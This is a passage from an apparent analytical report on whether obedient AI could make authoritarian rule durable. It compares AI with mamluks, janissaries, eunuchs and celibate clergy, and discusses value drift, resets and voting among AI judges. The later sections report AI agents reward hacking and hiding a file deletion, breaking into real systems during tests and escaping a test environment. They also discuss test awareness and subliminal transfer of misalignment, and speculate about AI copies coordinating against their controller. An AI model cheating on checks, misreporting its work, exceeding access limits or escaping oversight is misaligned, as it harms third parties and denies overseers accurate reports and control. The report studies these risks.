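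Obedient machines would not ask for a share of power. A ruler could have as many as he could afford without giving any general more power, as long as no general could take control of them.

### A chain of refusals

Soldiers, like a ruler's allies, risk less if they act together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of situation with thresholds. In a hypothetical army of 100 units, each unit refuses orders once a certain number of others, its threshold, have refused. One unit has a threshold of 0, so it refuses whatever the others do. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first refusal sets off the second, those two set off the third, and so on until all 100 refuse.

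If a single threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first unit still refuses, but every other unit is waiting for at least two refusals, so none of them follows. The two armies are almost identical, yet one disintegrates and the other loses a single unit. This may be one reason the collapse of an army so often surprises people.

Suppose the ruler replaces 40 of the original 100 units with machines that never refuse. Refusal can now spread to at most 60 units, but the result depends on which ones he replaces:

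| Units replaced by machines | Human units that refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The 40 most loyal | 60 |
| 40 chosen at random | 1 or 2 on average |
| The 40 least loyal | 0 |

If machines replace units at random, refusal stops spreading at the first machine it reaches, so the ruler does not need to know who is disloyal. Refusal is harder to stop in real armies, because many units may share a low threshold and a shocking order can lower all the thresholds at once. If an order to fire on children lowered every threshold by ten, about 16 units would refuse on average in an army where machines had replaced 40 of the 100 units at random, compared with all 100 in an all-human army.

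Whether 40 loyal units could hold the capital depends on how many soldiers the ruler has and what the other units do. In Leipzig, 40 percent of the force would have been 3,200 men against 70,000 marchers. They could have fired on the march but could hardly have pushed it back. In Beijing, 40 percent would have been at least 80,000 soldiers, ten times the whole Leipzig force and probably enough to hold the city.

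Those figures assume that the other 60 units stay in their barracks. If those units fight for the crowd, each of the 40 machine units would have to be 2.25 times as effective as a human one for the two sides to match. This estimate uses Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat at a distance, in which a side's strength is proportional to its quality times the square of its numbers. Most of the soldiers who held back in 1989 and 1991 did not fight their own government, so a ruler would more often face the easier case, in which the other units stay out of the fight.

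### How close armies are to replacing soldiers

Machines already do some of the infantry's work. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that its ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. But people control most of these machines remotely, and an operator can refuse an order just as a rifleman can.

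A drone pilot may be less likely to refuse orders than a soldier facing a crowd. The students in Beijing could talk to the soldiers because they were stuck in the same street. Nobody can bring food to a pilot in a bunker or ask him about his mother, so even weapons that humans control remotely would make refusal a weaker cause of decay.

Fully autonomous weapons would remove the operator too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued during the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The models have improved since then, but controlling a crowd is in some ways harder than fighting a war. The Leipzig plan called for splitting a march, surrounding its parts and arresting particular people. Flying drones can kill marchers but cannot take them into custody, so a ruler would need thousands of robots that work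 safely at close quarters. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1, but it expects that robots will need significant technical progress to match humans at all physical tasks.

Better equipment could also make repression less bloody and therefore easier to order. The police in Beijing complained afterwards that they had lacked tear gas, shields and helmets. A ruler who must choose between a massacre and a retreat may retreat, but would have less reason to do so if machines could detain 10,000 people without killing anyone.

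Machines would still need people to charge, repair and arm them. If one mechanic looked after 20 machines, a force of 8,000 would need 400 mechanics, far fewer people for the ruler to pay and watch. Their refusal would also take longer to have an effect. If half the mechanics had stayed at home like the Leipzig militia, the machines could still have worked that evening. A mechanics' strike might stop a crackdown that lasted months, but probably not one that ended in a night.

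Obedient AI would weaken refusal by enforcers at first, and would remove it once machines could do all the work of soldiers and police and no human had to pass on or carry out the controller's orders. The controller could still be reluctant to use force. In Leipzig and Moscow, much of the hesitation came from people at or near the top, and Yazov might still have looked at the crowd and called off an army of robots. But he would have had to make that decision himself, without officers who found reasons to delay. If machines in Leipzig had followed Honecker's telegram exactly, they would have attacked before Straßenburg had time to telephone the minister.

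### AI designed to refuse

Some developers want AI to be able to refuse orders, as soldiers can. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic argues that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and failed when enough soldiers, officials and citizens refused. Replacing those people with AI could remove that check, so Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such attempts need and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the winner to account, and whether the winner acts openly. Forethought proposes something similar, and also wants AI systems that help build other AI systems to refuse to give them secret loyalties.

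The main objection is that an AI able to refuse orders is harder to correct, and it could be wrong about who is acting lawfully. The Moscow plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister and the defence minister, and they announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. An AI army would have had to decide within hours whether that was true, partly from news reports the plotters controlled. Even Xu, after almost 40 years in the army, was unsure which bodies should approve the order he received.

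In Granovetter's model, identical machines would also all have the same threshold, so either all of them would refuse or none would. A usurper who deceived one model might stop a lawful government's whole army from defending it.

Anthropic separates refusing an order from resisting correction. Under its constitution for Claude, the AI may decline to take part in something, as a conscientious objector does, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to prevent people from shutting it down or retraining it. Its developers could therefore correct a mistaken refusal.

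A usurper who controlled the developers could correct a justified refusal in the same way. But that would take time and skilled people, some of whom might also refuse. Delay can be enough to make a crackdown or a coup fail. The march in Leipzig succeeded partly because Krenz called back too late, and the Moscow coup fell apart after one night of postponements.

This protection works best where the ruler does not choose the AI. A dictator could buy or build a model without this safeguard. He could also test in advance whether it would obey, by simulating the crackdown thousands of times and retraining the system until no copy refused. No earlier ruler could test his generals this way, and Deng learned what Xu would do only by giving him the order.

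## Earlier attempts to create loyal servants

Rulers who wanted obedient servants usually started by cutting a tie that might compete with loyalty to the ruler, most often the tie between a man and his children. *Celibate and Childless Men in Power* (Höfert, Mesley and Tolino, 2018) shows how widely pre-modern rulers relied on men without families. Some of these arrangements worked for centuries, although the servants often ended up controlling the ruler.

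### The mamluks of Egypt

The Arabic word *mamluk* means someone who is owned. From the ninth century the caliphs in Baghdad, and later many other Muslim rulers, bought boys from outside the Islamic world and trained them as soldiers. Unlike a local soldier, a slave from the steppes of Central Asia had no clan or home town nearby to divide his loyalty, and he owed his position to the man who had bought him.

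Ibn Khaldun admired the Mamluk system because each new group of recruits had the toughness that the heirs of settled dynasties lost. Petry's *The Mamluk Sultanate* quotes his description of how government buyers chose boys by tribe and paid more than the boys were worth to strengthen their loyalty. The boys studied the Quran in barracks, then learned archery, riding and fighting with lance and sword. Once they were ready to die for their masters, the masters doubled their pay.

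In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought at least 1,000 slave soldiers, called mamluks, as a bodyguard. He died in 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt, and the mamluks defeated the crusaders. When his son Turan Shah tried to replace their officers with his own men, they murdered him. Their loyalty to al-Salih had not passed to his heir. One of the officers soon became sultan, and in 1260 the mamluks beat a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. On the way home a general called Baybars, who had expected to receive the city of Aleppo as his reward, helped murder the sultan, Qutuz, and took his place.

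The mamluks ruled for 267 years, and *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate* (Humphreys 2005) notes how stable their borders were. Their sultans were much less secure. Humphreys counts 62 of them, who ruled for four to five years on average, compared with almost 22 for European kings under primogeniture. Between 1341 and 1382, twelve descendants of one sultan, al-Nasir Muhammad, held the throne. Historians generally call them puppets of the officers, as *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets* (Bauden 2009) explains.

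Slave armies may have made sultans less secure. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that Muslim and Christian rulers stayed in power for about equally long in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later lasted longer. They argue that European kings relied on local landowners for soldiers and so had to accept limits on their power, which made their rule more stable. A sultan with slave soldiers did not have to bargain with landowners. Europe and the Islamic world differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to slave soldiers.

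Mamluks could marry, but their sons could not join the ruling caste or inherit the land grants that paid their fathers. Mamluks got around the ban on inheritance by returning their grants to the army office, buying the land back as private property and putting it into religious endowments, with their descendants as administrators. Endowments had some protection from confiscation.

Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, measured the result with land surveys from 1376 and 1480. The area of the villages that the state used only for military grants fell from about 692,000 feddans to 65,000 (a feddan was about 0.64 hectares). These figures exaggerate the loss. About half of the villages became a mixture of grant and endowment, and the surveys do not show how the land in each was divided. The state had also moved a lot of land into a separate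 fund for the sultan's own mamluks, which grew from under 4,000 feddans to at least 336,000.

But the area held purely as endowments more than doubled, and many more villages were now partly endowed. Blaydes argues that the smaller tax base left the regime less able to cope with other problems, such as losing its near-monopoly on the pepper trade to the Portuguese. The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

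### The Ottoman janissaries

The Ottomans' own infantry, the janissaries, also began as slaves. Every few years, officials toured the sultan's Christian villages in the Balkans and took some of the boys. This cut the boys off from their parents and religion, and the sultan forbade them to marry while they served.

Officials looked for healthy, promising boys and had them convert to Islam. Most then spent several years working for Turkish farmers, learning the language and getting used to hard labour, before they entered the barracks. The most gifted went to palace schools and could become the sultan's chief minister. For about two centuries the system gave the sultans an excellent army and a counterweight to the Turkish nobility. Janissaries helped take Constantinople in 1453 and defeat the mamluks in 1517.

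The Janissaries began to act for themselves even while they were still banned from marrying. In 1446 they rebelled after the government reduced the silver in the coins it paid them. In 1512 they helped force Sultan Bayezid II to abdicate in favour of his son Selim.

During the sixteenth century the sultans relaxed the ban, and janissaries began to enrol their sons. Many also took up trades. The corps grew from about 8,000 men in 1484 to 38,000 in 1609, and by 1826 its rolls listed about 135,000 names. Many of these belonged to shopkeepers who drew military pay but would have been little use in a war.

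Sultans who tried to replace the janissaries risked being overthrown or killed. In 1622 the janissaries deposed and killed Osman II after rumors that he was planning a new army. Selim III created new regiments, and rebels, including janissaries, overthrew him in 1807. Mahmud II succeeded in 1826 because he had spent years winning over the artillery and the religious scholars. When the janissaries revolted against his new troops, his gunners shelled their barracks, and his men killed thousands of them.

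However, the janissaries never tried to replace the Ottoman dynasty, which outlived them by almost a century. They needed a sultan to make their privileges lawful, so each time they removed one, they accepted another from the same family.

### Palace eunuchs under the late Tang

Chinese emperors employed eunuchs because a man who could not father children seemed to have little reason to found his own dynasty. *Inside the World of the Eunuch* describes another belief that the stigma of castration would make a eunuch's family disown him, leaving him with only the emperor to rely on.

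Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), many eunuchs came from the far south, especially Fujian. According to Samurai Archives' *Eunuchs*, most were castrated young and grew up at court, where senior eunuchs adopted them and passed on their family names. Some later carried messages to provincial military governors and spied on them.

The Tang emperors gave eunuchs armies because ordinary generals had proved less loyal. In 755 a frontier general, An Lushan, began a rebellion that nearly destroyed the dynasty. In 783 mutinous soldiers drove Emperor Dezong out of his capital, and he afterwards put eunuchs in command of the palace troops, the Divine Strategy Army. The dynasty survived for more than a century after the mutiny, and one of Dezong's successors used the army to regain control of several rebellious provinces. Eunuchs also served some later emperors well. In the fifteenth century the eunuch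 admiral Zheng He led enormous fleets as far as East Africa and brought them home to his emperor.

Tang eunuchs founded families despite their castration. Hoeckelmann's *Celibate, but not childless* (2017) describes how they married and adopted sons, some of whom were not eunuchs. *Power Emasculated* (2020) uses their tomb inscriptions to trace "eunuch dynasties", lineages with several generations of eunuchs. More and more eunuchs also claimed descent from China's great clans, although eunuchs were supposed to be free of such families' influence.

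By the ninth century, eunuchs were choosing emperors and murdering some of them. In 835 Emperor Wenzong approved a plan to kill the eunuchs' leaders. His ministers announced that sweet dew, a lucky sign, had fallen in a courtyard where they had hidden armed men. The eunuchs who came to look noticed the men, rushed the emperor into the inner palace and called out the troops. They killed more than 1,000 people and had three chancellors executed in public, according to World History Encyclopedia. Wenzong remained emperor under the eunuchs' control until he died in 840.

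Wenzong had no force in the capital that could match the eunuchs' army. A later emperor got rid of the eunuchs only because a warlord, Zhu Wen, massacred them in 903. That left the emperor with no army except Zhu's. Zhu had him murdered the next year, then ended the dynasty and took the throne in 907.

### The celibate clergy of the Latin Church

In the tenth century many priests in western Europe had wives, and some passed their churches or church land on to their sons. Reformers in the eleventh century campaigned against both practices, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council declared that any marriage a priest entered into was invalid. The church did not want eunuchs, however, and from 325 it refused to ordain men who had castrated themselves to live more strictly (Barrow 2018, *The bishop in the Latin West 600–1100*). Celibacy therefore depended on priests' promises and on church discipline.

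Medieval priests learned their work in monasteries, in cathedral schools or by helping an older priest. In 1563 the Council of Trent told bishops to set up seminaries, which could take boys from the age of 12.

Celibacy has lasted much longer than the other three arrangements. The Latin Church still generally requires it nearly nine centuries after 1139, and bishoprics never became family property as many noble offices did. Kings also valued celibate ministers because, as Blaydes observes, a clergyman could not hope to found a dynasty.

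The ban limited inheritance but did not stop churchmen from favouring their relatives. Pope Sixtus IV, elected in 1471, made several of his nephews cardinals, and one of them later became pope. Many priests also had children in secret, and Blaydes points out that this hypocrisy damaged the church's moral authority.

A priest without a family could also be more loyal to the church than to the king who promoted him. In 1162 Henry II of England had his chancellor, Thomas Becket, made archbishop of Canterbury. Henry expected him to help bring the church under royal control, but Becket defended its independence. They quarrelled for years, until four of Henry's knights killed Becket in his cathedral.

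Priestly celibacy may have lasted partly because priests had no army, whereas Janissaries who wanted to marry could frighten a sultan. In the sixteenth century, priests who wanted to marry had to break their vows in secret or leave the Catholic Church. Many of those who left became Protestants and relied on sympathetic princes for protection.

### Which of these failures could AI repeat?

In all four cases the servants found ways to provide for their families, through endowments, places for their sons, adoption or jobs for their nephews. AI systems have no children to provide for, so obedient AI would remove this cause of decay among the servants it replaced. The engineers who looked after the systems would still have children, and might want to pass their posts or access on to them.

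The eunuchs, though, show that servants can have heirs without having children. A ruler might let his AI systems train the systems that replace them. If one system had an unintended aim, it could pass that aim to its successors, much as a senior eunuch passed his name and connections to the boys he adopted.

A corps can also develop its own interests when its members have no families to provide for. The janissaries who turned against Bayezid were defending their pay and influence, and the mamluks who killed Turan Shah were defending their jobs. Petry attributes some of the mamluks' behaviour to their training, which isolated them so that they would depend on their master and made them compete so that they would fight well. The isolation and competition also led them to look down on civilians and to think of themselves as a privileged caste that deserved a large share of the state's money.

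Copies of one AI system could coordinate more easily than mamluks could. A mamluk who wanted to kill the sultan had to sound out other officers first. A copy could predict what the other copies would do by considering what it would do itself, so they might all turn against the ruler without communicating. Researchers would need to test the behaviour of real systems to find out whether they would be obedient enough not to do this.

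Relying on AI alone would worsen a ruler's dependence on a single armed body. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of developing a fault that turns every copy against him. Over a century, the chance of at least one such fault is 63 percent. If he used two unrelated models, each able to stop the other, and was in danger only when both failed in the same year, the risk over the century would be about 1 percent.

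Two models would rarely be independent, because developers use similar data and methods. If a shared flaw had a 0.2 percent chance each year of turning both models against the ruler, the risk over the century would rise to about 19 percent. He would also need different people to run each model, since anyone who controlled both could turn them against him. He would therefore have to share power with more people, which he had hoped to avoid by using AI.

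Mahmud needed artillery to get rid of the janissaries because they would not disband when he told them to. A ruler would need a counterweight to his AI systems only if they stopped accepting correction, and by then it would be too late to build one.

### Wants that existed before training

Mamluks, janissaries, eunuchs and priests all wanted safety and status before their training, and most of them probably wanted children. Training could forbid or redirect these wants but not remove them. In Egypt, the mamluks kept speaking Turkic languages and mainly married slave women from their own homelands. Blaydes quotes Francis Fukuyama's view that a nobility limited to one generation "worked against the basic imperatives of human biology".

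An AI system's aims come from its training, so its developers do not have to suppress an older wish for sons or land. The return of family loyalties in all these cases is therefore little reason to expect the same of AI. The mamluks' pride in their caste is more relevant, because it came partly from their training. Their masters set out to teach them loyalty but also taught them to think of themselves as a privileged class.

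If training goes wrong, developers can also go back to an earlier snapshot, change the training and compare the results, whereas a sultan could not raise the same soldiers again from boyhood. But he knew roughly what disloyal soldiers would want, because they wanted what other people want, and he could try to buy them off. If an AI system picked up an unintended aim in training, its controller might not know what the aim was or what to offer.

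## How long the obedience of AI would itself last

This report has so far assumed that AI systems do whatever their controller orders. To rely on that, a ruler would need systems that obey when first deployed and keep obeying after years of learning on the job, and their replacements would have to obey too. A system could pass every test on its first day and slowly change afterwards, or it could stay obedient for decades and then train a successor that disobeys.

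### How well today's models obey

Companies already use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers have measured one kind of disobedience, called reward hacking, especially often. An agent that reward hacks finds a shortcut that satisfies the automatic check on its work without doing the job properly.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

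The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
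| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic monitor could miss some cheating. One task was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

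Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the anti-cheating instructions than without them.

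This looks more like the false harvest reports of 1958 than a mutiny. The agents were trying to complete the task, or at least to appear to have done so. An AI official has no use for a bribe, but if its training rewarded reporting good results, it might still report a full granary that it had not checked. Asking it afterwards would not settle the matter. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the rules had allowed it, which may have been an honest disagreement about what a written rule meant.

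Other incidents have been more serious. In another AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

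Anthropic blamed its own security practices and two faults in the models, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Such zeal could cause trouble even for a ruler who was willing to tolerate it. If he ordered such a system to find out who was leaking documents, it might break into a neighbouring country's network, and he would have to deal with the consequences.

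### What the tests can tell a ruler

The differences between models are encouraging for anyone who wants obedient AI. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a great deal. A ruler could choose the most obedient model and improve it. He could also give it fewer temptations than researchers do, since they design many of their scenarios to make cheating attractive.

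None of these tests measures loyalty to a ruler. A dictator would count an AI's refusal to help with an illegal seizure of power as a failure, even if its developer had designed it to refuse. The tests show that current training does not produce reliable obedience, but they last only hours or days, so they cannot show how a more reliable system would behave after fifty years in a ministry.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because of the hacking incidents. In November the company kept that rating for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. But models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. When Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, the readings linked suspicion of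 a test to a particular choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a model disobeys 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time when it does not. If it suspects half of its tests, the testers will measure a disobedience rate of 5.5 percent. When the model is sure that nobody is testing it, it will disobey almost twice as often.

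A ruler would care most about rare events, such as an offer from a general to join a coup. If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians can usually conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system would join fewer than one coup in a million, the ruler would need about three million simulated coups without a failure, all realistic enough that the system could not distinguish them from real ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists reasons for caution about the company's own tests, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow and that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

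### Protecting values from accident and experience

If a system obeys at first, the ruler has to keep it obedient. Preventing accidental damage to the stored system is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of corruption. A computer that keeps three copies and goes with the majority gets the digit wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, it gets the digit wrong about 0.001 percent of the time. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

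*AGI and Lock-in* explains that a computer can protect its calculations in a similar way, by performing each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The number of repetitions needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps in the calculation. Copies in distant places protect the system against fires and earthquakes.

Error correction protects a system against damage, but an undamaged system can still change by learning. People's values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions instead of a separate list of goals, so a new experience can shift them. Finnveden and his co-authors think AI systems might be similar. A system's goals also depend on how it understands other things. For example, if a ruler orders it to protect the party and the party splits, the system has to decide which half counts as the party.

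They suggest several defences against this value drift. An AI clerk that stamps permits could return to a tested snapshot every night. An AI engineer might need to remember months of work, so copies that had spent much less time on the project would have to approve each of its designs. These copies might not follow all its reasoning, but they could block anything obviously dangerous. Other systems would keep retesting the engineer in simulated crises.

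Finnveden and his co-authors also hope for tools that could read a system's internal workings well enough to find disloyal intentions. Such tools might also make a system believe that a test was a real situation. With them, a supervisor could learn that an argument had changed the engineer's goals without seeing the argument, which might change the supervisor's goals too.

The paper concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to, though it does not claim to have found every possible source. It mostly considers an institution that already dominates the world, which could forbid rival AI and spend as much time and money as it liked on checking its own. A ruler in an arms race, however, might have to use a new system before he had finished testing it.

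Drift would be harder to correct in an AI system bound to a dead founder's text, because only other AI systems could correct it, and they might have drifted in the same way.

### Five judges and one mistake

Finnveden and his co-authors would also have many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge important questions separately and follow the majority. Suppose five judges have to decide whether an order is genuine, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

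10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. But if the judges are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, exactly as often as a single judge.

Real systems would probably fall in between. Suppose half of each judge's mistakes come from a flaw that misleads all five at once. The majority would then be wrong about 5.1 percent of the time. Adding a thousand more judges would barely help, because the shared flaw alone would still make the majority wrong 5 percent of the time.

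Judges can also lose their independence by talking to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of each other's work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

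A ruler should therefore make his judges vote before they see one another's answers. Finnveden also suggests that copies discuss hard cases with one another, which conflicts with this. Discussion can bring out a fact that most of the judges missed, but it can also spread one judge's mistake to the others. The ruler could have the judges vote, discuss the case and vote again, then investigate any large change in the votes. Judges built on unrelated models would also share fewer flaws.

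Vaid's agents were trying to pass a test, and copying a trick that works is different from adopting a colleague's disloyal aims. Nobody has shown that a wish to overthrow a government spreads this way. But the experiments show that agents can behave differently in a group than they do alone, so a ruler who tested each system separately would not learn how the whole administration would behave.

### What a system loses when it is reset

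Resetting an AI system reverses any drift in its behavior, but also erases what it has learned. Suppose a customs service uses 10,000 AI inspectors, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting on any given day. If the service resets them every night, an average of one inspector drifts each day and is corrected by the next morning. If it resets them once a year, about 360 will have drifted by the end of the year.

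AI inspectors that start afresh every morning will not remember the smuggler they caught the day before, whereas an inspector with a year's experience might recognise him by his excuses. A smuggler who finds a trick that works on Monday can use it again on Tuesday at every port in the country.

The service could let each inspector leave notes for the next day, but the notes might pass on whatever had made the inspector drift, along with what it had learned about smugglers. Vaid found that agents that had seen one accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a completely new problem. When they could see no teammates' work, 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. A full reset would presumably have removed this effect, but a reset followed by a summary of the previous day's work might not.

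The institution could instead stop its individual systems from learning and update them centrally. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine researchers finding the smallest change that would give a trusted system a new skill, then testing the changed version thoroughly before use. The next approved update could teach every inspector to recognize the smuggler's trick. This is safer than letting 10,000 inspectors learn separately, but it is slower, and one bad update would affect all of them.

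How much a ruler should let an AI learn depends on its job. Stamping permits is much the same work from year to year, so he could reset the AI often and lose almost nothing. Catching spies, designing weapons and negotiating with foreign governments all require long memories and new ideas. Mistakes and disloyalty are also especially dangerous in these jobs, so he would run serious risks whether he reset the AI often or let it keep learning.

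Stopping technological progress would spare him the choice, but he would need to control nearly everyone who might invent something.

### Replacing one model with another

Even a perfectly preserved AI system will eventually become outdated and be replaced. Its successor will not be an exact copy, so error correction cannot guarantee that it has the same values. Suppose the ruler replaces his systems every five years, and each new generation has a 99 percent chance of being as obedient as the last. The chance that all of them obey would then be 82 percent over a century and 13 percent over a thousand years.

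Those figures assume that a failure is permanent. If the ruler notices in time that a new system is unreliable, he can switch it off and go back to the old one, so he should keep the old system in charge until he trusts the new one. But the old system may not understand everything a cleverer successor does. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest making each generation only slightly more capable than the last, and using several of the older systems, with extra computing power, to check each decision.

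Developers often use one model's output to train another, and this can pass on more than they intend. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training, although the training data never mentioned owls.

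The researchers repeated the experiment with a model they had trained to misbehave, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or disturbing answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of internal settings. If two models start with the same settings, a small step of training one to imitate the other's output will generally move its settings towards the other's, whatever the output is about.

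Loyalty could pass to the next generation of models in the same way as a liking for owls, and a ruler might be glad of that. But he could not tell from reading the training data what else was being passed on. He could prevent this inheritance by starting from an unrelated model, but he would then have to train and test its loyalty from the beginning.

A small fault can also grow into a larger one. In August 2026 Anthropic published research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA. Someone with access to the training could also give a model a hidden loyalty or poison its training data, and ordinary tests might not reveal either.

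### Does everything that lasts decay?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would keep its values just because it never died. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, he adds, but it "consistently rots". Some people expect AI to store its values in a separate part that learning cannot affect, but Hanson sees many reasons to doubt this.

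Old software goes wrong even when its files are intact, because the machines and programs around it change. Programmers have to keep adapting it, and each repair makes the next one harder. Hanson has argued that complex systems in general become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. An AI administration that had run for two centuries might therefore be full of old exceptions and repairs that no one dared to remove.

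Firms and nations are imperfect comparisons for obedient AI, because they change as members leave and people with different aims join, and obedient AI could remove that source of change. A government could also save a copy of an AI with a simulation of the computer it was built for, and the copy would run exactly as the AI had on its first day. If newer systems became too tangled, AI programmers could redesign them from scratch, which is often too expensive with human programmers.

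But these replies do not remove the difficulty. The old snapshot would still lack any information about the intervening centuries, and the clean design would be another replacement that might not obey. Hanson's argument shows that copying and storage alone would not prevent AI values from drifting, though it does not show that they must drift. A regime would therefore have to keep checking for drift long after anyone could remember the last failure. Human institutions often neglect such checks, and AI inspectors might be better at continuing them.

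In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch gives further reasons to expect autonomous AI to make authoritarian states less secure. These states control people by threatening them with prison or worse, but no one can imprison a program or frighten it into confessing. They also depend on loyalty, sacrifice and commitment to the cause, which Veitch thinks AI can only simulate. Finally, he expects AI to take many people's jobs, which would leave the regime with more discontented citizens.

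A controller who can retrain or delete an AI system does not need to punish it or need it to feel loyal. Honecker would have been satisfied with soldiers who had no feelings about him, provided they cleared the streets of Leipzig. Simulated loyalty would fail the controller only if it stopped when the system had a chance to escape his control. Citizens without jobs might hate the regime, but they could no longer hurt it by going on strike, and AI police would not refuse to act against them.

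Veitch's argument is much stronger for a system that has already escaped. If it copied itself to computers abroad, the controller could no longer correct it, and threats would be useless too. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. They were only trying to get a better score. If a ruler's agents escaped in the same way, the ruler would have no families to hold hostage and nothing to offer that would bring the agents back.

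## Foreign rivals, outside ideas and new technology

Some of the pressures that ended past regimes came from foreign countries, new inventions or bad harvests, and would have existed even if every soldier and official had obeyed. A regime with a loyal army and honest tax collectors could still lose a war or go bankrupt.

### Conquest and isolation

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire was then about ninety years old and took tribute from several million people. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered, joined the Spaniards, as many of the empire's subject towns did later. Smallpox, which the invaders had brought, killed the emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, after less than three months on the throne. In 1521 Cortés besieged the capital, Tenochtitlan, with tens of thousands of native allies and a small fleet built for its lake. The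 defenders held out for more than ten weeks.

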